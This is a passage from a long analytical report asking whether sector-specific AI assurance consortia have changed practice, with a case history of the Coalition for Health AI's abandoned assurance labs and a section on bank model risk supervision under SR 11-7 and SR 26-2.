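# What sector-specific AI assurance consortia have actually changed in practice

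## What AI assurance consortia do and how to tell whether one has changed anything

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and reporting the result to someone who relies on it. A hospital may need it to learn whether a vendor's diagnostic software works on the hospital's own patients, and a bank supervisor may need it to learn how a lender tests its credit models. An AI assurance consortium is a standing group of separate organisations, usually including competitors, that sets or applies shared practices for this checking. Such consortia now exist in health care, in finance and among the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They have published a great deal and signed up many members, but it is harder to establish whether they have changed any deployment decisions, meaning choices to buy, release, restrict,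 modify, delay or withdraw an AI system.

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) applies it to measuring how an AI system behaves, evaluating the risks and communicating the findings. The techniques range from bias audits, which look for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, to conformity assessments, which check before a product goes on the market whether it meets the relevant requirements. All of them need agreed criteria. In the guide's words, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The need for someone to agree on those criteria is a large part of the case for consortia.

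*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from accountancy, and it distinguishes assurance from audit. In the paper's account, an audit focuses on what a system produces, usually after deployment, and tends to be punitive. Assurance also covers how the system was built, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. Other researchers use "audit" for both, so the label is a poor guide to what the work involved.

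Developers, the organisations that deploy AI systems, and outside firms that sell assurance can all check those systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, but judged the quality of their services unclear and the technical standards unfinished. It also noted that firms under audit may hold back information that assessors need. In response, the government planned its own consortium, which would work with the AIQI Consortium, an existing international body. In its first year, the new consortium was to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors require. These may be sensible first steps, but publishing all three documents would not show whether anyone had checked an AI system better than before.

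### Four functions

Consortia and their partners write guidance, test products, certify organisations or share information about failures. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that includes health systems and technology firms, writes guidance for hospitals. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs a benchmark that measures how often chatbots give hazardous answers. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, aims to certify organisations through its work with the Coalition for Health AI. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, shares information about failures among its members.

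Each function can change decisions in a different way. Guidance has an effect only if someone reads it and has the staff and data to follow it. Testing matters if it gives buyers new information before they purchase and a bad score has consequences for the seller. Certification has an effect when some applicants fail or have to change something to pass, and when customers, insurers or regulators treat those without it differently. The UK government also saw a danger in certifying assurance processes while best practice is still forming, because a certificate can imply a consensus that does not exist and stays fixed as practice changes. Information about failures helps if it reaches another member in time to act, but members usually exchange it in confidence, so this function leaves the least public evidence.

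Guidance is the easiest of these to produce, and health care has plenty of it. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched 10,175 records and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems, from consortia and many other sources. They scored each from 1 to 7 on implementability, which covers feasibility, obstacles, resource needs, sustainability and transferability to other settings. Seventeen scored 3 or less on implementability, and 14 scored 3 or less on the methods behind them. The implementability scores suggest that most frameworks were published without explaining what it would take for a hospital to comply, but they rate documents and do not prove that hospitals did not use the frameworks.

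### From output to outcome

A consortium can make a difference only through a chain of events. For example, it might publish a guide to local evaluation, which means testing an AI model on the data of the organisation that will use it. The guide is an output. If a hospital joins the consortium and its board makes the guide hospital policy, that is formal adoption. Procedure changes if the hospital's analysts then start testing candidate products on past patient records before purchase. A deployment decision changes if the tests show that a product sold to predict sepsis misses too many cases, and the hospital turns it down or makes the vendor rework it. The outcome changes if fewer patients then deteriorate unnoticed than would have done otherwise.

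The evidence is harder to obtain at each step. The document itself proves the output. A member list, a signed pledge, a board minute or a certificate proves formal adoption. Showing a changed procedure requires records of the work, such as dated test reports, staff hours or a budget line, or testimony from the people who did the job before and after. The analyst who runs the tests is a better witness here than the executive who signed the policy. Showing a changed deployment decision requires identifying the system, the decision and the reason for it, for example through a purchasing committee's record that it delayed a product because the product failed a local test. Showing a changed outcome requires data on patients, borrowers or users, and a comparison for those data.

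Membership counts measure only formal adoption. If a consortium grew from 50 members to 500, its membership list would look the same whether all 450 new members had rebuilt their purchasing processes or none had changed anything.

An unchanged decision does not always mean that assurance failed. If every product passes a test, the test may be too easy, or vendors may have improved their products because they knew the test was coming. It is more informative to know whether any systems failed and whether the organisation deployed them anyway. Companies announce memberships but seldom announce cancelled products, so a lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

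Few people have studied anything beyond procedure. Kim and colleagues define an evaluation method's effectiveness as a causal link between using it and getting the desired effect, such as finding a fault in a system. They report that most existing methods lack empirical validation of that link. They tried their own method on two real systems, a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, which is a real but early result. The researchers assumed, as a widely accepted premise, that a better process causes better outcomes, and noted that testing this properly would need long-term studies across many domains.

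### Symbolic adoption

Sociologists have been writing about the gap between formal adoption and changed procedure for about half a century. Researchers kept finding that people in organisations paid little attention to many formal offices, policies and programmes in their daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations accumulate them anyway because they provide legitimacy. An organisation with the expected parts looks prudent to courts, funders and customers, whether or not the parts do anything. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. A firm commissions econometric forecasts that perhaps no one reads or believes, because they reassure investors and give managers proof of due care if a plan fails. An AI policy or a consortium's logo could likewise make an organisation look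 prudent without changing its daily work.

General rules fit particular cases badly, so an organisation that followed them to the letter would work less well, and one that inspected itself closely would record the mismatch. Organisations therefore let their formal structure and their actual work diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in their example, treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments accept credentials at face value because that arrangement is more stable than inspection. This part of the theory is uncomfortable for consortia because it concerns the organisations that do the checking. A certifier that read a hospital's AI policy but never asked for any model's test results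 would fit the description well.

The theory also predicts more ceremony where output is hard to appraise, because success there depends more on having the right forms. Where buyers can easily inspect and judge a product, efficiency tends to decide who succeeds. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can examine one by one, with high school graduates, who are harder to discredit. Many AI products are more like the graduates. A hospital cannot tell from a sales demonstration how a model will perform on its wards, and the standards for finding out are unsettled. This is only a reason for suspicion, since Meyer and Rowan's 1977 paper is a set of propositions with illustrations, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

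There is firmer evidence that the same formal act can mean quite different things in different firms. *Explaining institutional decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed large US corporations that adopted share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing for more control over managers. Some firms carried the programmes out, while others left them more symbolic than substantive. A count of adopted programmes would not have distinguished the two groups.

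This is symbolic adoption, which means taking on a policy, membership or certificate without a matching change in practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call it policy–practice decoupling and argue that it is no longer the more common form of decoupling. For example, a hospital's policy can require local tests that nobody runs. In the other form, means–ends decoupling, people do what the policy requires, but the activity has little to do with the goal. A hospital might test every model on last year's records, as its policy requires, but never check whether its doctors act on the alerts. Bromley and Powell think this form has spread because demands for accountability now push organisations to do what they say they do. They say it complicates internal structures, keeps organisations in a state of perpetual reform and draws resources away from their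 main purpose.

Proof that staff do the work a policy requires shows that the policy isn't empty, but it leaves open whether the work achieves anything. Researchers of corporate social responsibility have run into the same difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) is part of a shift from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking how the programmes affect the environment and society.

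Organizations can fail to follow a policy they have adopted without acting in bad faith. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly sampled nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The plans varied remarkably, as did their use. The researchers attribute symbolic adoption to a lack of will or a lack of capacity. For *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. When units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes not. A small hospital with no data scientist can sincerely sign an AI policy that it cannot carry out, and lending it staff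 would help more than stricter enforcement.

Defenders of consortia reasonably reply that symbolic adoption can later become real. Meyer and Rowan themselves observed that people who publicly commit to a formal structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Later research describes employees whose posts existed for show but who tried to do the job as written, until the gap between policy and practice became hard to sustain. Growing outside scrutiny can have a similar effect. A hospital that adopts an AI policy merely to satisfy its board may still have created a committee, a budget and a person whose name is on the policy. An early survey that finds many unused policies may therefore understate their eventual effect. But if the defenders are right, practice at the same organisations should move towards policy over time, and their argument is much weaker if this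 has not happened after several years.

### What would have happened anyway

Even when practice has really changed, a consortium may not be the cause. To find out, we would have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened had the consortium not existed. Nobody can observe that, so researchers often compare members with non-members. But the two groups may have differed before anyone joined, which is called a selection effect.

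A hypothetical group of 100 hospitals, half well resourced and half poorly resourced, shows how large the error can be. The well-resourced hospitals are more likely both to join a consortium and to test AI locally, but within each half, members and non-members test at the same rate.

| Hospitals | Members | Members that test | Non-members | Non-members that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well resourced | 30 | 27 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
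| Poorly resourced | 10 | 3 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All | 40 | 30 (75%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |

The testing rate is 75% among members and 50% among non-members, even though membership had no effect. The whole gap comes from which hospitals joined. Three quarters of members are well resourced, compared with one third of non-members, a difference of about 42 percentage points. The testing rate is 60 points higher among well-resourced hospitals than among the others. Multiplying these two differences (0.42 × 0.60) gives the 25-point gap.

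The bias can also hide a real improvement. Suppose 10 well-resourced and 30 poorly resourced hospitals join, perhaps because the consortium offers free help, and membership raises testing rates by ten points, to 100% in the first group and 40% in the second. Then 22 of the 40 members test, or 55%, against 42 of the 60 non-members, or 70%, so members' testing rate is 15 points lower even though joining raised it.

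In both cases, the solution is to compare hospitals with similar resources. This works if the researcher has measured resources and no other difference between the hospitals matters. But datasets don't record whether a hospital has an energetic chief information officer who would have introduced testing with or without a consortium. Following the same hospitals before and after they join removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but not the bias from hospitals that joined because they had already decided to start testing.

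Better data on members would still not show everything a consortium changed. Most consortium guidance is free to download, and if non-members use it too, the gap between members and non-members understates the consortium's effect. But without the consortium, a regulator or a professional society might have written a similar guide, or a stricter one. Statistics on members mostly measure what membership does for a hospital. Judging what the consortium's existence does for a sector requires historical evidence about the order of events, the reasons people gave at the time, and sectors that had no such body.

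### What each kind of evidence can show

Organisations' own public statements call for particular caution. Brandtner (2021) compared organisations' survey answers about their management practices with the text of their websites and found frequent mismatches in both directions. Some organisations made symbolic displays of good management for the public, while ratings led others to play down practices they had. The kinds of evidence below all go beyond such statements to some degree, but each misses different things.

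| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Case history of a consortium | What it produced and when; which plans became working services | What the sector would have done without it |
| Findings by bank supervisors | What examiners saw inside the firms they inspected | Practice elsewhere; whether the law or an industry framework caused it |
| Surveys | How many organisations report a procedure, and which ones | How well they carry it out; cause, where stronger organisations join more often |
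| Certification records | Who passed and, if published, who failed | Practice between reviews; whether applicants changed anything to pass |
| Pilots and reviews | Decisions to deploy, alter or stop a system, with reasons | How often this happens outside the pilot |
| Outside checks on pledges | Whether a company's conduct matches a specific promise | What the company would have done without the pledge |
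| Statistical studies of older safety bodies | Differences in measured results between members and non-members, after adjustment | The influence of unmeasured differences; whether the result carries over to AI |

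## Case history of the Coalition for Health AI

The leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) said they would build a national network of assurance labs, outside facilities that test AI products on health data before hospitals use them. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found the coalition in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and became its first chief executive when it relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024. Its members included Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft. Membership grew from more than 1,500 organisations in March to more than 3,000 by November, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). CHAI had not certified any labs by then.

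### The plan for assurance labs

Nigam Shah, John Halamka, Suchi Saria and colleagues made the case for the labs in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), published in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that there was a gap between having guidance on evaluating medical AI and applying it. The country also had no public mechanism for testing models objectively and following their effects on care. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) reported that they were also concerned about software that regulators do not review, such as models that automate billing or look for early signs of disease. Researchers had run many trials of AI models, but each used different criteria, so buyers could not easily compare products.

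*Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2024), written for a general audience, lists five jobs for the labs. They would measure a model's accuracy and bias, check its performance in different groups of patients, and study whether clinicians could use it. They would also simulate the effects of deploying it, given a hospital's policies and staffing, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

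Halamka and Cerrato preferred a shared network to the alternatives. They argued that small hospitals would fall behind the large academic centres if every hospital built its own lab, and that big AI developers would face an obvious ethical problem if they ran commercial labs.

CHAI planned to certify labs run by other organisations. Its *Building Trust in Health AI* said the coalition would apply ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and promised that evaluation results would be public. Each lab would hold data from its own part of the country. A hospital with mostly urban Black patients could then look for a lab that would test a product on similar patients' records.

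Shah and colleagues had suggested starting with a few labs that would try different approaches. Anderson was more ambitious. In a March 2024 talk covered in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, he said he expected about 30 labs to be running that year, with report cards in a public registry. He compared the labs to the independent testers whose safety stickers appear on electrical goods. Asked what success would look like within a year, he named technical standards adopted by the industry and an evaluation framework in use at a diverse set of thriving labs.

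By August, CHAI was promising to announce two labs by the end of the year. It said roughly 32 member organisations were interested in becoming labs.

### What members were still asking in October 2024

About 80 people from member organisations discussed the labs at CHAI's summit in Las Vegas that October. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes a meeting that did not settle who the labs' customers would be or who would pay.

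Participants agreed that a company seeking clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which might want independent validation beforehand, should pay for it. But many algorithms never need FDA clearance. A hospital might also want a product tested on patients like its own before buying it, and participants disagreed about who should pay for that. A vendor that paid might expect an endorsement in return, and would probably add the cost to its price. If the hospital paid, the quality of the testing would depend on its budget, so this arrangement would do little for the rural hospitals that CHAI wanted to help. One doctor from a large academic centre suggested splitting the bill, with the developer's share rising over time.

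The labs' finances were also uncertain. One attendee compared the range of AI products in medicine to a microwave, a boat and an airplane. Testing each product well could take specialised knowledge, but a lab that specialised in one kind of imaging algorithm would probably not earn enough to stay in business.

It was also unclear who could be trusted to run a lab. The likely candidates were AI companies, health systems and academic medical centres, and some of those centres develop many algorithms themselves. Hospitals and companies worried about exposing their intellectual property to a lab inside a competing institution. Anderson told Axios that labs should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose products they validated. This condition was sensible, but it would have been hard to apply to organisations that built, bought and sold the same kinds of product.

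Public money can solve part of the payment problem. UMass Chan Medical School and MITRE launched an assurance lab in March 2024, and the school's *For Companies* page describes independent validation there as a publicly funded service. CHAI's plan for about 30 labs had no comparable source of funding by October.

### Why CHAI dropped the labs

The two promised labs were not in place by the end of 2024. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, an investigation that appears to date from February 2026, Anderson said the concept had collapsed near the start of Donald Trump's second term because of a series of conversations.

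One of them, in early 2025, was with a hospital he described as among the best resourced in the country. It was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models, and at that rate it could not afford to oversee many more. The hospital was struggling with AI governance, which here means tracking whether models already in use still work, whether their performance is drifting, and whether they fail for some groups of patients. Testing models before purchase would not have removed that cost. Other hospitals told CHAI similar things, and it decided to help them govern their AI instead of helping them choose it. Anderson now calls the labs a misstep. He said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about testing before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring after deployment.

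Intellectual property and conflicts of interest had been obstacles throughout. Fierce Healthcare describes intellectual property as a particular problem for labs at academic medical centres. But Anderson gave neither as his reason for ending the plan, and it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

His explanation is plausible but incomplete. Monitoring was one of the five jobs in the original proposal, so demand for it was a reason to start there, but not enough reason to abandon the labs. The unresolved question of payment probably mattered more than he suggests, because a hospital that can barely afford to monitor its existing models is unlikely to buy additional tests from a lab.

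The change of administration may also have mattered. Days before Trump took office, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a plan in which it said it might consider rules to encourage public–private validation of AI. Such rules could have brought the labs customers. Anderson did not cite the loss of that prospect as a cause, but the timing makes it hard to rule out.

Buyers still need evidence before they purchase AI tools. In December 2026, Anderson said that the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). The American Heart Association, working with the company Dandelion Health, has adopted a smaller version of the lab idea, limited to predictive AI for cardiovascular and related conditions. This is closer to the modest start that Shah and colleagues recommended.

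CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025. On 3 June, Anderson told members at Stanford University that "the assurance labs are not dead", after a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT had reported that they were.

### From certified labs to partners

CHAI replaced the labs with what it called assurance resource providers. The first, in late May 2025, was BeeKeeper AI, which offered to test heart-failure models on data from two medical schools but had no models in testing or in its pipeline. A CHAI spokesperson said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* that vendors could decide whether to publish their results, whereas the 2024 plan had called for public report cards.

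In June CHAI added Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. These companies mostly do a different job. Signal1, for example, sells software that hospitals use to manage and monitor their own AI tools. Hospitals may well need this, but it is not a substitute for an independent lab's evaluation.

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that many of the companies interested in the labs were now in the new programme, and that the change was largely in name. The dates three companies gave fit this account poorly. Signal1 said its formal relationship with CHAI began in February 2025, and Complira and ALIGNMT AI said they joined that spring. Signal1's co-founder, Mara Lederman, said she knew little about the labs because her company had arrived after the effort ended, though Signal1 acknowledged that it had probably been in contact with CHAI earlier. Fierce Healthcare could not establish whether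 the 32 interested companies ever heard that the plan had changed.

CHAI also dropped the word "certified". Signal1 signed its certification agreement in October 2025. On 11 February 2026, a Signal1 representative told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was rebranding the programme and had asked companies to stop calling themselves certified immediately. Anderson said CHAI had moved to a broader Partner Program because hospitals wanted "a whole ecosystem of tools and frameworks". He did not mention any fault in the companies' products.

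Lederman defended all this by comparing CHAI to a startup, which might change its language every three months without anyone minding. The comparison is fair for strategy, since persisting with labs that nobody would pay for would have been worse. But it works badly for a certificate, because a hospital that relies on one needs it to mean the same thing next quarter.

Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, according to one of them, and the terms are not public. If any of those startups are also partners, CHAI has a financial interest in the sales of companies it recommends to hospitals.

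Much of this account depends on the Fierce Healthcare investigation, which also quotes an unnamed executive who worked closely with CHAI and said it had "thus far failed to deliver". A note at the end discloses that the reporter accepted a job at a healthcare AI company while reporting the story, and that the company was not a source. Readers may reasonably give slightly less weight to the article's tone and the anonymous criticism. The central facts are more reliable, because Anderson confirmed the end of the labs on the record and the partner companies supplied the dates.

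### The political dispute

CHAI's close ties to the Biden administration brought it attention and then criticism. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2024 that Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT, and Troy Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, held non-voting seats on CHAI's nine-member board. Critics saw the beginnings of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. At a congressional hearing in May 2024, Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said assurance labs did not "pass the smell test". Jeff Shuren, who then ran the FDA's medical device centre, replied that the agency might consider anything useful CHAI produced, but that neither worked for the other.

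In June, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA asking it to explain its role in the labs. They supported the aims but warned against handing FDA responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place. In July the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024), an industry group, complained of a "cozy relationship" between officials and CHAI. Tripathi and Tazbaz left the board that month. Tripathi said he left because he had become chief AI officer at HHS, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

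Anderson answered the complaint about small companies in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. He said that about 700 of the 3,000 members were startups, which joined to understand their customers, and that they outnumbered the technology giants in the working groups because each company had one seat in a group. His answer is reasonable for the working groups but weaker for governance, because the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors.

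The harshest attack on CHAI came in October 2025 from Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner. They wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its backers "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". They said HHS would not let any private group act as a government-backed regulator and would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised the article and warned of a "regulatory cartel".

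Anderson wrote to members that CHAI "has no regulatory mission or role", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. He later said the attack had surprised him because CHAI had met with officials repeatedly, always at their request.

Anderson was right that CHAI never had legal power over anyone's product. O'Neill's more careful complaint was that startups might feel they had to join and submit their work to people with ties to their competitors. That worry had some basis while HHS was considering rules to encourage private validation, but by October 2025 both the prospect of such rules and the plan for a national network were gone. The same Becker's article still credited CHAI with two assurance labs, which suggests that the change of direction had gone largely unnoticed. Anderson dates the collapse to early 2025, so the October attack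 cannot have caused it.

CHAI may have lost members because of the article by O'Neill and Makary. STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reported on 10 October that Amazon had not renewed its membership and that Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company linked its decision to the administration. Microsoft then left too, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, stepped down from CHAI's board. Fierce Healthcare attributes both departures to the article, which is a natural guess given the timing but goes beyond what the companies said. Anderson replied that no hospitals or other care providers had left, and that several had joined, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health system.

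The unnamed executive thought the quarrel had done some good, and that CHAI had since paid more attention to its members and less to its brand's position.

### The 2025 impact report

CHAI's own account of its achievements is the natural place to look for changed decisions. In March 2026, CHAI (2026) announced its 2025 impact report with a set of counts and endorsements, which are sorted below from output to outcome.

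| Claim in the announcement | Link of the chain |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 active members of working groups, with 15 to 80 or more experts at each meeting | Work towards an output |
| More than 650 members at CHAI's events and more than 300 new members in its online forum | Participation, which comes before adoption |
| More than 220 downloads of working-group publications | An output reaching readers |
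| Partnerships with the Joint Commission and the national association of community health centres | Formal adoption |
| A University of Texas System official says joining has helped it establish frameworks and best practices | Formal adoption, and perhaps changed procedure |
| The head of Ferrum Health says the Partner Program gives hospitals a shared reference point | An output, described by a company in the programme |

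The download count is surprisingly low. The announcement gives it as a total for 2026, which would cover about ten weeks. Even if each download came from a different member organisation, fewer than one member in thirteen downloaded anything. Readership could be much larger, because members can share documents and people in the working groups had no need to download the results.

The University of Texas endorsement comes closest to describing a change in practice. The system's chief AI and digital officer, Peter McCaffrey, said it needed its campuses to approach AI in the same way, and that CHAI had helped. A common framework across a large university system could easily alter what its hospitals buy, but the announcement gives no example of a campus handling a product differently and mentions no purchase, refusal or withdrawal.

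When Fierce Healthcare's investigation appeared, CHAI had released only a framework for its planned playbooks. CHAI now lists governance playbooks and guides to AI in Medicaid eligibility among its announcements for May 2026, and in October it released a playbook on AI intake. It also started a cybersecurity working group in August, and *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reported that more playbooks were planned for it. CHAI therefore delivered documents it had promised, if later than members might have hoped, but their publication doesn't show that practice changed.

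### The model card and the federal rule

CHAI's model card can influence purchasing decisions more directly. A model card is a short standard document covering a model's purpose, development, testing and limits, and CHAI presented its version as a kind of nutrition label. Vendors and hospitals in its working groups agreed on the minimum information that would satisfy buyers. For example, the card describes training data in general terms without revealing the data. Anderson told Gizmodo that the card therefore did not require companies to give up their intellectual property.

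Developers fill in the card themselves. Under the original plan, the labs would have provided separate, independent evaluation reports, according to a Health Podcast Network summary of an interview with Anderson. Without those reports, a hospital reading the card relies mostly on the vendor's own claims. Fierce Healthcare reports that Signal1's software can generate a CHAI model card for its customers, which suggests the card has become part of a working product. The card's existence doesn't show whether a purchasing committee has ever turned down a tool because of one.

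Since January 2025 a federal rule has required similar disclosures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-technology blog, explains that developers of certified health-record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they offered, including its funder, intended patients, training data, known risks and performance. Certification matters commercially because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

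HHS has now repealed the model card requirement, with effect from 28 December 2026. The repeal was part of a December 2025 proposal that would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, issued in October 2026, kept the repeal but removed only 14 criteria, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) described it as significantly scaled back. Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal nondiscrimination rules.

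A large majority of public commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. This is a good objection because a card that influences one purchase can affect thousands of patients whose doctors never see it. But the commenters' case would be stronger with records of committees that had changed their choice of software because of the cards.

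The repeal will also make CHAI's influence easier to judge. As long as federal law requires much of the same information, a vendor that completes CHAI's card may be doing little more than it would have done anyway. From 28 December, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it in their contracts. If vendors keep completing the card and hospitals start refusing products without one, there will be much stronger evidence that CHAI has influenced them.

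## Industry frameworks and bank supervision in finance

Supervisors oversaw model testing at large US banks for about 15 years before the industry published a framework for AI. Bank examiners can ask to see a bank's test results and press it to do better, and the Coalition for Health AI never had examiners like these. This makes it hard to say what industry groups in finance have achieved, because much of the checking in banks may have nothing to do with them.

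Banks call this work model risk management. It means listing the models they use in decisions, having independent staff check them, and monitoring them afterwards. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on it, SR 11-7. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also supervises banks, replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and softer document, SR 26-2.

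### How a bank checks a credit model

Suppose a bank uses machine learning to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the text of SR 26-2, the tool counts as a model because it applies statistical theory to turn data into an estimate, whereas a spreadsheet that only adds up the applicant's debts does not.

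The developers write down the model's purpose, train it on past loans and test it on others. They may also have to justify its complexity. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and described their methods in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Some banks made developers build a simpler model for comparison and show how much better the complex one performed.

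The bank then enters the model in its inventory, a central record of every model in use or under development. At the banks MAS reviewed, an entry generally listed the model's purpose, its approved uses and countries, its owner, its risk rating and any exceptions to bank policy. If the small-business department later wants to borrow the personal loan model, the inventory will show that nobody has approved it for small businesses. The risk rating determines how much checking the model gets. A model that decides who receives a loan needs more checking than a model that forecasts cash machine withdrawals.

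Before launch, validators who did not build the model examine its design and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. In a hypothetical example, bank policy requires action when actual defaults exceed 1.25 times the predicted number.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 8,000 | 240 | 248 | 1.03 |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 60 | 150 | 2.50 |
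| All | 10,000 | 300 | 398 | 1.33 |

The model fails overall, but nearly all of the error comes from self-employed borrowers. It predicted that 3% of them would default, and 7.5% did. The validators could reject the model or send it back to the developers. They could also approve it for salaried applicants only, while loan officers keep assessing the self-employed by the old method. This last option is a deployment decision because it restricts the model's use.

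The head of lending may want to launch the full model anyway. The validators then need what supervisors call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. If they lack that standing, the head of lending can ignore even an excellent report.

The bank keeps checking the model after launch. It might set an early warning at a ratio of 1.10 and require retraining at 1.25. If a recession raises defaults enough to push the ratio past these thresholds, the bank has to adjust, rebuild or retire the model. MAS saw similar tiered thresholds at some banks, and noted that a few might also have kill switches for critical systems such as trading.

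Under SR 26-2, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

### What bank examiners changed

Banks and their supervisors were checking models before SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter. The OCC issued guidance for examining credit-scoring models in 1997, and SR 11-7 cites an OCC bulletin on validation from May 2000. Banks also had their own reason to check models, since a bad credit model loses money. The 2011 guidance extended supervisors' attention from validation to a model's whole life, including its development, use and governance. The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017.

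*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, attributes substantial compliance spending to SR 11-7. Banks set up regular validation cycles, documentation standards and model risk departments. Orrick gives no figures, but lawyers who advise banks are well placed to see what their clients spend money on.

A case study by the consultancy RSM Canada describes how FDIC examiners put pressure on an unnamed US bank over its model risk programme. When they arrived, the bank had just put someone new in charge of model risk, who had not yet had time to study the programme. The examiners judged it inadequate, issued several formal findings, some marked for immediate attention, and set a tight timetable for repairs. RSM sells help with such repairs, so it had reason to pick a dramatic example. Even so, the case shows that guidance can directly change a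 bank's procedures when examiners visit, issue written findings and set a deadline.

Supervisors also changed what banks asked of their suppliers. Lukas Becker reported in *Black box blues* that the Federal Reserve had told banks to validate third-party risk models properly before the next round of regulatory stress tests. The banks asked vendors to reveal how their models worked, but the vendors refused to varying degrees, and some banks feared missing the deadline. The vendors did not answer to the Federal Reserve, and it is unclear how much information the banks obtained.

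This scrutiny continued until shortly before the guidance changed. FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a set of procedures for examiners dated October, covers how often a bank monitors its models, what accuracy it requires and what it must do when performance deteriorates. It also covers the evidence a bank may require from vendors to show that a model works as expected. An institution that uses only a few vendor models may not need a separate policy for them.

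Much of the validation work may have been wasted. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported banks' complaints that they were using scarce staff to validate models of limited importance. If the banks were right, some of this work was means–ends decoupling, in which a procedure is followed but does little to achieve its purpose. The complaints are also good evidence that procedures had changed, since banks would be unlikely to complain about work they were not doing.

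There is much less public evidence on deployment decisions. None of these accounts gives the number of models that banks restricted or withdrew because of a validation, or an estimate of the losses the banks avoided.

### SR 26-2 and what banks had asked for

The agencies issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and generally exclude smaller banks unless they have unusual exposure to model risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the definition of a model is also narrower than before.

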